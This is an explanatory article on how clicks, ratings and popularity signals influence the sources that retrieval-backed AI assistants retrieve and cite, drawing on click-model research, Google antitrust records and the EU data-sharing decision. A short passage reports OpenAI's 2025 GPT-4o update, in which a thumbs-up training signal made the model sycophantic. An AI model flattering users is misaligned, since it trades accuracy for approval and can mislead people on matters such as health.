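# How User Ratings, Clicks and Popularity Shape Which Sources AI Assistants Trust

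## How can a user's rating affect which sources an assistant uses?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot write their answers with a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict which words come next. A model that relies on its training alone has no information about events after its training data ends, and it sometimes produces plausible but false statements. Developers therefore let the assistant search the web or another collection of documents. The assistant gives the model what it finds along with the user's question, and the model writes its answer from those documents. Engineers call this grounding, or retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), and an assistant that works this way is a retrieval-backed assistant.

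*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. It found that a growing share of answers on all four platforms involved a web search. Models still differ widely in when they search. Given the same 1,000 prompts, GPT-5.3-chat searched for 140 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825.

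An assistant cannot read the whole web for each question, so ranking systems choose a small number of pages. Some of these systems learn from what earlier users did, so a click on a search result or a thumbs-up under an answer can change, perhaps only slightly, which sources the assistant shows other users.

### From a question to a cited answer

Suppose someone asks an assistant how much vitamin D to take in winter, and three web pages offer an answer. A national health agency's guideline recommends a modest daily dose. Members of a long, much-visited forum thread report feeling better on ten times as much. The blog of a company that sells vitamin D tablets recommends the dose they contain.

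The assistant usually rewrites the user's question into one or more short queries before searching. OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example of a researcher who asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target CCR8. ChatGPT might first search for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and, after reviewing the results, send a narrower query about a single compound. In the donated conversations, ChatGPT averaged about three queries for each prompt that led to a search, Grok between four and five, and Claude fewer than two. The wording of a query already affects which of the three pages fits it best. For example, "recommended vitamin D dose adults" suits the guideline, while "vitamin D winter how much do people take" suits the thread.

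A search system then pulls a first set of candidates from an index that may cover billions of pages. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a common design in which the index holds each document in two forms. One form lets the system match exact words and numbers, and the other lets it match meaning, so a page can surface even if it uses a synonym for the search term. This step has to be fast, and it returns many irrelevant pages.

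A slower and more discerning component, the reranker, compares the query with each candidate and puts the candidates in a new order. *Test-time Corpus Feedback* (Rathee, V and colleagues, 2025), a survey of retrieval methods, points out that reranking cannot recover a relevant document that the first retrieval missed. If the search system overlooked the health agency's guideline because the file was badly labelled, the reranker cannot consider it, however good the guideline is, and only a fresh search could bring it in.

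After reranking, only the highest-ranked passages go to the model. *A Hybrid Retrieval and Reranking Framework for Evidence-Grounded Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a pipeline on Amazon's cloud services that recorded the top 20 passages for each query and passed only the top five to the model. In such a design, a page that slips from fifth place to sixth is left out of the answer, so even a weak user signal can decide which of two closely ranked pages is used. Consumer assistants gather more material. Amani and colleagues counted an average of 43 web addresses per searched prompt for ChatGPT, 41 for Grok, 17 for Claude and 14 for DeepSeek, though a search engine returning an address does not prove that the model made much use of the page.

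Finally, the model writes the answer and usually cites only a minority of the pages. ChatGPT cited 13% of the addresses its searches returned, Claude 20%, DeepSeek 34% and Grok under 2%. The citations are an incomplete guide to where an answer came from. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, Amani and colleagues found that 14% to 53% of claims, depending on the platform and the setting, were supported by a page that the search returned but the answer didn't cite. Some of those claims may have come from the model's training instead, but a reader could well get the forum's vitamin D dose without a link to the forum.

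### User signals and source authority

A user signal is any record of user behaviour that a system learns from. The most deliberate kind is an explicit rating, such as a thumbs-up, a star score, or a choice between two answers shown side by side. Clicks are less deliberate but far more plentiful. A search engine stores them in a click log with the query, the results on the page and their positions, and often finer detail. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025), in its remedies opinion in the antitrust case against Google, lists how long a user hovers over a link and how quickly the user clicks back from a page. A popularity signal is a score based on how many people clicked, viewed, voted for or downloaded something, such as a forum thread's upvote count. These kinds overlap, since adding up a click log over many users produces a popularity signal. Any of them may track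 accuracy well or poorly.

These signals may change source authority, which here means how likely an assistant is to retrieve a source, to cite it, and to side with it when sources conflict, regardless of how much trust the source deserves. These three likelihoods can differ for the same source.

Search results vary sharply between assistants. In the donated conversations, Reddit and YouTube dominated the results that ChatGPT and Grok received but were absent from Claude's. If the vitamin D thread is on Reddit, it has a fair chance of appearing in ChatGPT's or Grok's results and almost no chance of appearing in Claude's. This selection happens before the model reads anything. Citation narrows the sources further, and the cited pages came from domains that ranked higher in Tranco, a public ranking of websites by popularity, than the search results as a whole.

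The best evidence on conflicts between sources comes from a laboratory test. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) pairs of contradictory facts about fictional people, places and products. They measured how the probability of each answer changed when each fact carried the name of an invented source. The models favoured government sources most, then newspapers, then private persons and social media users. By that ordering, they should favour the guideline over the thread. But repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse the preference, so the models might still favour a thread that several other retrieved pages have copied.

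A source's name also matters when agents choose among items. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) had 12 models search for products, hotels and scholarly papers. They compared pairs in which one item met one requirement fewer than the other and the model picked only one of them. When the worse item came from a source the model generally favoured and the better one from a source it generally avoided, the models chose the worse item a median of 68% of the time, compared with 2% when the sources were reversed. Hiding the source names weakened the preference. These results establish that source authority exists and can outweigh merit, but not that users' behaviour created it.

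### Four routes from users to sources

A steering channel is a route by which users' behaviour changes a source's authority, whether or not anyone intended it. Four are worth separating because they act at different points between the question and the answer.

**Clicks can affect many assistants through the search engines whose rankings they use.** Google tells website owners that its AI search features use its core Search ranking systems to find the pages that answers are based on, and a witness in the antitrust case testified that Copilot "relies heavily on how Bing is ranking the results". Such rankings are based partly on clicks. One Google signal, Navboost, measures how often users click a given page for a given query over the latest 13 months, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's notes, *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025). FastSearch, the system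 that grounds Google's Gemini models, uses a different set of signals, RankEmbed, which Google trains on search logs and on scores from paid human raters. If most people who search for vitamin D doses click a discussion thread, it may therefore rank above a guideline before the model reads either. Clicks have this effect by changing which pages are chosen. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that Google does not use click-and-query data in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its Gemini models.

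An assistant can also use people's ratings of its answers to re-rank the documents behind them. *FLAIR* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes an internal Microsoft assistant for software engineers that does this. It stores the question, the document and a score between −1 and +1 for how useful the document was, then moves the document up or down when somebody asks a similar question. Suppose a health insurer used the same design on a collection that held all three vitamin D pages. If a few customers liked an answer drawn from the company blog, the blog could rank higher for the next customer who asked about doses. A few ratings might be enough because ratings are scarce. In the usage data from two Microsoft products, only 2.4% and 4.4% had any user feedback. Because FLAIR's assistant is a workplace tool with its own documentation, it is direct evidence that the mechanism works in practice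 but only indirect evidence about assistants that search the open web.

**Ratings of whole answers** change the model, or the choice of model, but not the ranking of pages. In preference tuning, developers train a model to produce the kind of answers that people rated higher. They commonly begin by collecting ratings and training a second model, the reward model, to predict them. The assistant then writes many practice answers, the reward model scores each one, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. OpenAI also compares candidate versions by releasing them to a small number of users and counting their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and side-by-side preferences.

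A thumbs-up of this kind covers tone, length, content and sources together. If people prefer answers full of personal experience, training could favour a model that relies on the forum thread even when the guideline is in the same set of documents. Song and colleagues deliberately produced a simple version of this effect by training models on pairs of items in which one source more often accompanied the better item. The models learned to prefer that source. Those pairs came from an experiment, and it is still an open question whether ordinary users' ratings contain a similar pattern.

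Popularity figures in the text of a retrieved page can influence a model even if no ranking system uses them. Schuster and colleagues gave fictional newspapers circulation figures and fictional social media accounts follower counts, and all 13 models tended to side with the source that had the larger number. A line such as "14,000 upvotes" at the top of the vitamin D thread might have the same effect, although they did not test upvotes. They compared newspapers with newspapers and accounts with accounts, so their results don't show whether a large count could lead a model to trust a forum over a health agency.

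The routes also differ in how quickly they take effect. A count shown on a page takes effect as soon as the model reads it. Document ratings take effect when the operator next refreshes the search index. Ratings of whole answers take effect only with a new version of the model. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in roughly the model's first year in ChatGPT.

### In what sense the influence is hidden

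This influence is hidden because the people at each end of it, and sometimes the company in the middle, lack the information they need to notice it. It need not be secret, though. Companies say openly that they learn from feedback, and much of what outsiders know about click logs comes from public court records.

People who rate an answer do not know that their rating may affect sources. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* tells users that feedback on an answer may make the whole conversation available for training, even if they have opted out of training. Anthropic's *Is my data used for training* explains that when a user gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the company stores the related conversation for up to five years. Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* is the broadest, stating that feedback helps improve these AI-written summaries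 "for everyone". Nobody can tell from these statements whether a thumbs-up for a friendly answer about vitamin D will make the assistant more likely to use the thread that the answer cites.

The later reader sees a citation but not how it was ranked. ChatGPT shows links in the text and, often, a button that opens a list of sources. OpenAI says only that "multiple factors" determine the order of its search results. A reader who opens the vitamin D thread can judge its content, but can't tell whether it was cited because it matched the question well, because thousands of earlier searchers clicked it, or because past raters liked similar answers. The reader also can't see that the guideline ranked just too low to be included.

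The company that runs an assistant may not measure how ratings affect its sources. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model markedly more sycophantic, or eager to please and validate the user, and OpenAI judged that a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. Offline tests had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but no test in the release process tracked sycophancy, and OpenAI launched the update, then began to withdraw it three days later. The problem was the manner of the answers, and OpenAI reported nothing about their sources. But a shift from guidelines towards forums would be harder to notice than a change in tone, which shows in every conversation, because someone would have to count citations across many answers.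 Some companies could not trace such a shift to the search ranking even if they looked. Those that base their assistants' answers on Google results through Vertex AI, Google's cloud service, receive information from the results but not the ranked results themselves.

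## What do clicks and ratings measure?

A click records that one person chose one result from a list. Before a search engine can treat that choice as evidence about the page, it has to allow for other influences, especially the order of the list. People click results near the top more often than results further down, even when a lower one would serve them better. This is called position bias. Ratings of an assistant's answers mostly avoid it because there is usually only one answer to rate, but few people leave ratings, and those who do often don't know whether the answer is right.

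### The examination model

People can only click a result they have noticed. Guo, Liu and Wang (2009), in *Efficient Multiple-Click Models in Web Search*, call this the examination hypothesis. It splits the probability of a click into two factors:

P(click) = P(user examines the result) × P(result looks relevant, once examined)

The simplest version is the position-based model, in which the first factor depends only on the result's rank and the second only on the page and the query. *Position bias in features* (2024) describes it as a common model of behaviour in learning-to-rank, the branch of machine learning that trains systems to order results. The second factor is called appeal below because it concerns how a result looks to the searcher.

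Suppose the health agency's vitamin D guideline is at rank 1, where 80% of users look at it, but its title is dry and only 30% of those users find it promising. The forum thread is at rank 4, where only 20% of users look at it, but 90% of them find it promising.

| | Rank | Examined | Appeal | Click rate | Click rate ÷ examined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page A (guideline) | 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.3 |
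| Page B (forum thread) | 4 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.9 |

Ranking by raw clicks would keep the guideline ahead, but dividing each source's clicks by the number of times users examined it would raise the thread's rank, because its estimated appeal would be three times the guideline's.

### Inverse propensity weighting

The general form of this correction is inverse propensity weighting. The propensity is the probability that a user examines a result, and each click counts for one divided by that probability:

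estimated appeal = (1/n) × Σ cᵢ / p(kᵢ)

Here n is the number of times the engine showed the page for the query, cᵢ is 1 if the i-th showing led to a click and 0 if it didn't, kᵢ is the page's rank in that showing, and p(k) is the probability that users examine rank k. The average value of cᵢ is p(kᵢ) × appeal, so dividing by p(kᵢ) leaves only the appeal. In 1,000 showings, the guideline would get 240 clicks, each weighted by 1/0.8 = 1.25, for a total of 300. The thread would get 180 clicks, each weighted by 5, for a total of 900. Dividing by 1,000 gives an estimated appeal of 0.3 for the guideline and 0.9 for the thread. Because each showing has its own weight, the formula can also combine clicks a page received at different ranks.

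*Position bias in features* notes that the method is unbiased but has high variance, because a few clicks at a rarely examined rank carry very large weights. With 100 showings of each page, the standard error would be about 0.05 for the guideline's appeal and 0.19 for the thread's.

The method also depends on four assumptions. First, users must have some chance of examining each page, because weighting cannot correct for a page that never gets a click. Second, the engine needs accurate examination probabilities. It can estimate them by randomly swapping results and measuring how click rates change, though some users then see worse results. Errors in these probabilities distort the estimate of appeal: if 30% of users examined rank 4 but the engine used 20%, a thread with a true appeal of 0.6 would get an estimate of 0.9. Third, examination must depend only on rank, not on the other results.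 Fourth, once a user has examined a result, its rank must not affect whether they click.

Researchers still build on this model. *Embedding Surgery* (Amendola, Mallia and Perego, 2026) proposes a way to correct rankings in the kind of meaning-based search that many retrieval-backed assistants use. The paper simulates clicks by assuming that users examine the result at rank k with probability (1/k)^η, where η sets how steeply attention falls. With η = 1, half of users examine the second result and a quarter examine the fourth.

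### How people read a page of results

Experiments with real searchers have found both of the last two assumptions wanting. Craswell, Taylor and colleagues (2008), in *An experimental comparison of click position-bias models*, altered the ranking of a major search engine for live users, recorded how clicks changed, and compared four explanations of position bias. Simple position models fitted poorly, both the one in which some users click the first result indiscriminately and the one in which attention just decays with rank. For the top ranks, the best explanation was a cascade: users read from the top down and leave as soon as they find something worthwhile. If rᵢ is the appeal of the result at rank i, the cascade model gives

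P(click at rank i) = rᵢ × (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × … × (1 − rᵢ₋₁)

Under this model, the chance that a user examines the forum thread depends on the three results above it. If their appeals are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, then 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 21% of users reach the thread at rank 4. If the first result's appeal rises to 0.8, only 6% do. An engine that kept using 20% for rank 4 would badly underestimate the thread's appeal. *Cascade Model-based Propensity Estimation for Counterfactual Learning to Rank* (Vardasbi, de Rijke and Markov, 2020) criticizes existing methods for estimating propensities as if clicks followed the position-based model, when users often behave as the cascade model predicts.

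The cascade model fitted clicks lower down the page less well than a model that ignored position, according to *Papers from WSDM 2008 on click position bias and social bookmark data* (2007), a blog post on the work. Craswell and colleagues suggested that searchers may first click whatever looks good near the top and, if that fails, scan the whole list before choosing. The cascade model also allows only one click per search. Guo and colleagues added a probability that the user returns to the list after a click, and tested the result on 8.8 million searches from a commercial engine. Their model predicted clicks better than one that ignored position, except on rare queries, where they advised less confidence in relevance estimates based on clicks. Assistants often write long, specific queries, which probably have few past clicks.

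Click logs don't record which results people looked at, but eye tracking does. For *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (2005), Joachims, Granka and colleagues asked Cornell students to answer ten questions with Google, such as where the tallest mountain in New York is, and obtained usable eye recordings from 29 of them. The students looked at the first and second results almost equally often but clicked the first far more often. Google may have put the better result first, or the students may have favoured whatever was first.

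To tell these apart, Joachims and colleagues recruited a second group of students and got usable recordings from 16. Some saw Google's normal results, some saw the top two swapped and some saw the whole list in reverse. None of them suspected anything. Separate judges compared the results' titles and snippets without knowing their order. In the swapped group, when the judges preferred the result shown first, students clicked it alone 15 times and the second result alone once. When the judges preferred the result shown second, students still clicked the first alone 10 times and the second alone 7 times. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2007), a longer account of the work, reports that a difference this large would be very unlikely by chance (p = 0.003). The researchers conjecture that students trusted Google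 to put the best result first, an effect known as trust bias.

Trust bias breaks the fourth assumption because a result's rank influences people even after they have looked at it. Dividing clicks by the probability of examination can't remove this bias, and later methods model it separately. For example, *Mixture-Based Correction for Position and Trust Bias in Counterfactual Learning to Rank* (2021) treats click rates as a mixture of two distributions, one for relevant results and one for irrelevant ones, and estimates which group each result belongs to.

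The students also used their own judgment, though. When the list was reversed, the average position of a clicked result moved from 2.66 to 4.03, so they did look further down for better results. The results they clicked were still worse, averaging 2.45 on the judges' ranking, where 1 is best, compared with 2.10 in the normal list. A page can therefore get clicks partly because the pages around it are poor.

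Comparing the results a person clicked with those they skipped is more reliable than counting clicks. If someone skips the second result and clicks the third, the third probably looked better to that person. Preferences inferred this way agreed with the judges 80.8% of the time. Guessing would agree 50% of the time, and two judges agreed with each other 89.5% of the time. This is good evidence that clicks carry information about relevance, despite the small student sample and a results page of ten plain links, unlike today's.

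### Appeal and accuracy

An engine that removed all position and trust bias would have a correct estimate of appeal. In the vitamin D example, it would move the forum thread above the health agency's guideline. That is the right result for searchers who want to read about other people's experience, but the correction makes the ranking worse for those who want a safe dose, because the formula doesn't account for whether a page is true.

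A search result can become more appealing while the page it links to stays the same. *Google on presentation bias in search* (2010), a blog post, describes research in which Google staff tested how bold type in a result's title and summary affected its click rate, to learn how far people choose eye-catching results over the most relevant ones. The supplement company could likewise get more clicks by writing a more appealing title for its blog post, without improving its advice.

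Most people also click before they have read the page. Joachims and colleagues checked how much this matters by having judges assess the pages themselves. Judgments based on titles and snippets agreed with the preferences inferred from clicks 83.1% of the time, compared with 78.2% for judgments of full pages, a difference that was not statistically significant. Snippets were thus a fair guide to relevance. But the judges were assessing relevance to the question, and a page can be highly relevant to a question about doses even if it recommends ten times the proper dose.

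Simulated clicks can hide this problem altogether. Amendola and colleagues had no real search logs, so they simulated three kinds of user. The "noisy" user, on reaching a result, clicks it with probability 0.8 if it is highly relevant and 0.2 if it is irrelevant, and even the "near-random" user slightly favours relevant documents. A simulation like this can test whether a ranking method copes with careless users, but not what happens when people are systematically drawn to an attractive page that is wrong, because the relevance grades set the click probabilities.

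### Votes that follow earlier votes

People often give upvotes and star scores after reading, so these look more like judgments of quality than clicks do. But most sites display the running total, which influences the next voter. Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor measured this effect in an experiment published in *Science* in 2013. It ran for five months and covered 101,281 comments on a news-aggregation site that MIT News describes as similar to Reddit. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Shows How Reddit Users Are Like Sheep*, the researchers gave 4,049 comments one artificial up-vote, gave 1,942 one artificial down-vote and left the other 95,290 alone. They assigned the votes at random, so the groups should have been equally good on average.

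The first person to see a comment with an artificial up-vote was 32% more likely to up-vote it too, and these comments ended with ratings 25% higher on average. Artificial down-votes had no lasting effect on ratings. They attracted some further down-votes but also prompted other users to vote the comment back up, and Taylor (2013) explains in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* that the two effects cancelled out. The up-voted comments' ratings rose partly because people changed their opinion and partly because more people voted, on a site where most votes were positive anyway. The size of the effect varied with the topic.

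The 14,000 upvotes on the vitamin D thread are therefore not all independent judgements, and some may result from a handful of early votes. A 25% rise wouldn't by itself turn an ignored thread into a hugely popular one, but it could easily determine which of two similar threads gets more upvotes. Correcting for position would not remove this effect.

### Who rates an assistant's answers

There is much less research on people who rate AI assistants. For *Constraining Participation* (2024), Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023, six months after ChatGPT launched. They recruited through social media, developer forums and Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and particularly sought people who had already given feedback.

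Of these respondents, 76% had used the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, 63% had compared a regenerated answer with the original, and 29% had written a comment. Just over half of those who used the thumbs said they did so about half the time or more when using ChatGPT. Because of how the respondents were recruited, these figures don't show how common rating is. The Microsoft usage data mentioned earlier suggest that it is rare.

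The survey is more useful on who the raters were. More than three-quarters were aged 18 to 34, 63% were men, and 41% had seriously used AI or data science tools before ChatGPT. Daily users were somewhat more likely than others to use the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Among the 78 respondents who had used none of the three feedback features, the most common reason was not knowing the option existed. Cooper and Zafiroglu warn that their sample isn't representative of ChatGPT's users or its raters. The respondents were also early adopters, surveyed when about one in seven American adults had tried ChatGPT, so today's mix of raters may be quite different.

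Some users do try to report errors. Only the 152 respondents who had written comments were asked about their motives. Their most common main reason was contributing to AI development, followed by commenting on a particular use, reporting technical faults and suggesting new features. Social and ethical concerns came last. When asked which feedback was most useful, they most often mentioned bugs and incorrect information, along with speed and the general quality of answers.

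In the whole sample, 78% felt confident that they could evaluate systems such as ChatGPT and give feedback on them, but the survey didn't test whether they could. How well people can judge an answer depends on the task. Someone who asks for a piece of code can run it, so a thumbs-down after a crash is good evidence of a fault. Someone who asks how much vitamin D to take usually doesn't know the answer. Unless they check the guideline, they can judge only whether the response was clear, addressed the question and fitted what they already believed. A wrong dose may do no noticeable harm for months, long after the person has rated the answer. The rating may therefore reward confidence, a pleasant tone or, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o, flattery.

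Checking AI answers is hard even for people whose job it is. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had two annotators, one of them a specialist in code and mathematics, review samples of AI answers. In one check of 110 samples, the annotators lacked the knowledge to judge 16. They also said they couldn't guarantee that a revised answer contained no new errors. Choosing the better of two long answers was so hard that the researchers had a model do it.

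### What users notice and models miss

That study's main result still supports the use of user feedback. Earlier research had suggested that the corrections people write mid-conversation are too noisy to help a model much, but Don-Yehiya and colleagues suspected that the problem was how researchers measured the benefit.

One experiment started with 500 difficult questions, mostly on programming, mathematics and logic, and answers from OpenAI's o3 model. Gemini 3 Flash created 2,000 faulty answers from these by planting four kinds of error. It swapped cause and effect, left out an essential detail, replaced a name with a related but wrong one, or reversed a logical condition. It also wrote simulated user feedback on each faulty answer. Gemini 3 Flash and a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, then tried to improve the answers with and without this feedback. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checked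 whether the planted error was gone.

Gemini 3 Flash removed the error in 86.3% of cases without feedback and in 95.6% with it. The smaller model, Qwen3-8B, improved from under half to about four-fifths. The researchers also extracted 1,000 real complaints and corrections from public collections of conversations. On these, feedback raised the share of revisions that addressed the user's complaint from 70% to 89% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 26% to 53% for Qwen3-8B.

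They then had Gemini 3.1 Pro compare the two revisions, a common way to evaluate AI answers. They looked at cases where only the revision made with feedback solved the problem, so a competent judge should always have chosen it. For Gemini 3 Flash's revisions, the judge chose it in 54.6% of cases with planted errors and only 34% of cases with real errors, with ties counted as mistakes. It tended to reward changes of style over corrections of substance. Models were also worse at recognising corrections they could not have made themselves. When Gemini 3 Flash judged the smaller model's revisions, it chose the correct one 87.7% of the time for errors it could fix without help and 72.2% for errors it could fix only with feedback. This suggests that people supply information the models lack, and that a company relying on AI judges alone could lose some of it.

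The planted errors provide firmer evidence because the researchers knew what was wrong, but they are also more artificial because the simulated user was always right. For the real conversations, the test was whether a revision did what the user had asked. This gave an advantage to a model that had read the request, and a revision that followed a user's mistaken correction could count as a success. Human annotators also agreed only weakly with the automated checks on this part of the data (a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), so the 34% figure is uncertain. The models used the feedback only to revise a single answer. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect the benefit to carry over to training, but they did not test it.

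Most of the feedback was also far more informative than a thumbs-down. In a smaller test, the simulated user said only that the answer was wrong. For Gemini 3 Flash, this raised the share of corrected errors by 3.4 percentage points, compared with 9.3 points when the user explained how to fix the problem. For Qwen3-8B, the increase was about 10 points, compared with 32 with an explanation. Even a bare complaint helps, at least when it is justified. But unlike a thumbs-down, a comment that the cited page gives the maximum safe dose of vitamin D, not the recommended one, shows the developer exactly what went wrong with the source.

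## How do search-engine clicks decide which web pages an assistant reads?

Few people comment on an assistant's sources, but almost everyone who uses a search engine leaves clicks that its operator can learn from. Most of what outsiders know about those clicks comes from two legal cases about Google's dominance of web search. In August 2024, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly through exclusive distribution agreements, and it chose remedies in September 2025. In July 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, specified which search data Google must share with rivals, including AI chatbots. The court and the Commission both had to determine what clicks do for a search engine and whether they also help an assistant.

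### Navboost and the record of past clicks

The court found that user data improves Google's results at every stage of the search process. Google keeps much of this data in Glue, which the court describes as a "super query log". For each search, Glue holds the query and the user's language, location and type of device. It also holds the ten main links, any maps, images or other features on the page, and what the user did there, such as clicking, hovering and lingering.

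Navboost is the part of Glue that covers ordinary web results. One witness called it a "memorization system" and "just a giant table". It lets Google look up what earlier searchers chose after typing the same query, without assessing the content of the pages. Suppose 50,000 people search for "vitamin D winter dose" in a year, and 9,000 of them click a forum thread while 4,000 click a health agency's guideline. Navboost would hold those totals, perhaps after a correction for position bias, and Google could use them to move the thread up regardless of which page gives the safer dose.

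Navboost's 13 months of data come from users worldwide, and Bing would need more than 17 years to collect as much. But past clicks are little use for a query that nobody has typed before, and most distinct queries are rare. According to the trade publication PPC Land's (2026) account of the Commission's decision, when Google prepared a dataset for European rivals, it kept a query only if at least 30 signed-in users had typed it in 13 months, and it also removed results that few people had seen. The filters removed between 90% and 100% of unique queries but only 30% to 40% of all searches. Navboost therefore has plenty of evidence about a small set of common queries and very little about the rest. An assistant's query such as "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" is probably not one of the common ones.

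### RankEmbed and FastSearch

RankEmbed, the deep-learning model that Google trains on search logs and human raters' scores, can handle queries that Google has never seen. According to the court, the logs are a portion of 70 days of searches (the percentage is redacted in the public version of the opinion). A trial exhibit from the U.S. Department of Justice instead describes a sample from one month of search data. The two descriptions may refer to different versions of the model, since Google later built a successor called RankEmbedBERT.

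According to the same exhibit, RankEmbed represents each query and each document as a list of numbers and compares them with a dot product:

score = q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + … + qₙdₙ

Here the q values describe the query and the d values describe the document. This example uses two numbers for each, though real systems use long lists. If the vitamin D query is (0.9, 0.4), the guideline is (0.8, 0.2) and the forum thread is (0.6, 0.6), the guideline scores 0.80 and the thread 0.78. Training on new logs might move the thread to (0.7, 0.6), which would raise its score to 0.87 and put it ahead of the guideline, even though neither page had changed.

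Training of this kind can also spread a preference from one query to others. If searchers often choose discussion threads when they ask about supplements, the model may rank threads higher for a supplement question that nobody has asked before. The raters' scores could have the opposite effect if raters prefer official guidance. Google has not published how it balances clicks and raters' scores.

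The evidence on how well RankEmbed handles rare queries is mixed. Pandu Nayak, a Google vice president, testified that RankEmbedBERT "particularly helped with long-tail queries", meaning rare ones. The Justice Department's exhibit describes RankEmbed as high in quality on common queries but sometimes poor on rare ones. Both can be true if RankEmbedBERT, the later version, improved on a weak starting point. The court also found that Google trained RankEmbed on a hundredth of the data it had used for earlier ranking models and got better results. Such a model still relies on clicks, but the number of clicks may matter less than it once did.

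FastSearch connects these logs to Gemini. It uses RankEmbed's signals to produce what the court calls "abbreviated, ranked web results that a model can use". It is faster than ordinary Google Search because it retrieves fewer documents, but its results are lower in quality. The Gemini app receives these results through Vertex AI, along with parts of other Search features that outside customers don't get, such as the Knowledge Graph, Google's database of facts about people, places and things.

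The court did not establish how much a given change in clicks alters the pages Gemini reads. Its passage on FastSearch does not mention Navboost, so Navboost's 13-month click table may not affect the Gemini app. Navboost probably has a more direct effect on AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of Google's results page. An expert for the government testified that AI Overviews use a language model to summarize search results.

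### Other companies that use the same rankings

Microsoft's Copilot works in a similar way. A Microsoft witness testified that it writes a query, sends it to Bing, and reads the results "just as if you were a human". Microsoft's witnesses also said that its AI products treat search results as fact, so poor results lead directly to poor answers. There is less evidence that clicks affect Bing's ranking. The witness agreed that queries new to Bing could improve its pattern matching, which suggests that Bing learns from its logs, but the court described Bing's methods in much less detail than Google's. There is therefore good evidence that Bing's ranking affects which pages Copilot cites, but it is only likely that users' clicks do too.

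Some of Google's competitors rely on it for search results. The court found that Google had agreed to give Meta access to search results for grounding its models, and that it had several other grounding agreements through Vertex AI. According to a Google slide shown at the trial and reported by MLex, a regulatory news service, Vertex customers received lower-quality web results than the Gemini app did, and Anthropic would get no more than Vertex offered, "if not less". The slide is evidence that Anthropic had some access to Google's grounding service, but it does not establish which searches Claude's answers depend on.

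OpenAI also asked Google for a grounding partnership, and Google declined. An OpenAI witness testified that quality problems with outside search providers had led the company to build its own index. One engine's click history can already affect several companies' assistants, but contracts and commercial decisions determine which ones.

### What the US court ordered Google to share

The court treated Google's user data as a gain from its illegal agreements and ordered the company to share part of it with "qualified competitors". These competitors will receive the user data behind Glue and the click-and-query data behind RankEmbed, at the marginal cost of supplying it. They will get at least two releases, up to a limit the court planned to set later. Google does not have to share its models, ranking signals or human raters' scores. Competitors can also get one snapshot of basic information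 about the pages in Google's index, but not Google's measures of each page's popularity and quality.

The government also asked for the user data that Google uses to train its generative models, but the court refused. Google uses some "Search data" to train MAGIT, the model that shapes the text of AI Overviews, but the government never explained what this data was, how much Google used or how important it was. The court found no proof that Google's advantage in search data made its AI answers better. The government's expert offered only a "logical implication" that a better search index would produce better grounded answers. The Gemini app had no distinct advantage over its rivals on tests of factual accuracy.

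This is the most direct ruling on whether click data improves an assistant's answers. It is based on the evidence in a 2025 trial and doesn't prove that clicks make no difference. For example, Gemini could have had better web results but a model that used them less well. Still, the evidence the court received is not enough to support the claim that more click data leads to more accurate answers.

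The terms of the final judgment followed in December 2025. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) confirms that the judgment covers AI products if one of their main functions is answering questions on a wide variety of topics. Qualified competitors must meet security standards, show that they plan to compete, and renew their status every year. The court expected Microsoft, DuckDuckGo and OpenAI to meet these requirements without difficulty.

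### What the European Commission decided

The Commission acted under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that imposes special duties on the largest online platforms. Article 6(11) requires Google to share anonymized data on rankings, queries, clicks and views with other search engines. Google had been offering a dataset since March 2024 but had only one licensee, which bought just a small sample. The decision of July 16, 2026 sets out what Google must do instead. The Commission did not find that Google had broken the law, and it imposed no fine.

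The Commission's view of AI goes further than the US court's. According to PPC Land, the Commission concluded that ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral's chatbot have innovative language models, but that Google's chatbots are better at searching for and retrieving web content because of the data Google Search has accumulated. The two authorities considered somewhat different questions, as the Commission focused on finding pages and the US court on the quality of finished answers. The Commission also extended to chatbots a general argument about search engines, that more users produce more data and more data produces better rankings. That argument is plausible, and the court accepted it for ordinary search, but it does not show how large the advantage is for an assistant.

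The new dataset will be far more detailed than the old one:

| | Google's earlier dataset | Data required by the Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Average rank over three months | Place on the page in each search, with the neighbouring results |
| Clicks | Total for each result | Order and duration of clicks, and returns to the results page |
| Attention | None | Dwell time, viewing, hovering and scrolling |
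| AI features | AI Overviews | AI Overviews and AI Mode |
| Location | Country | Usually a region of 150,000 to 800,000 people |
| Delay | 4.5 months on average | At least seven days |
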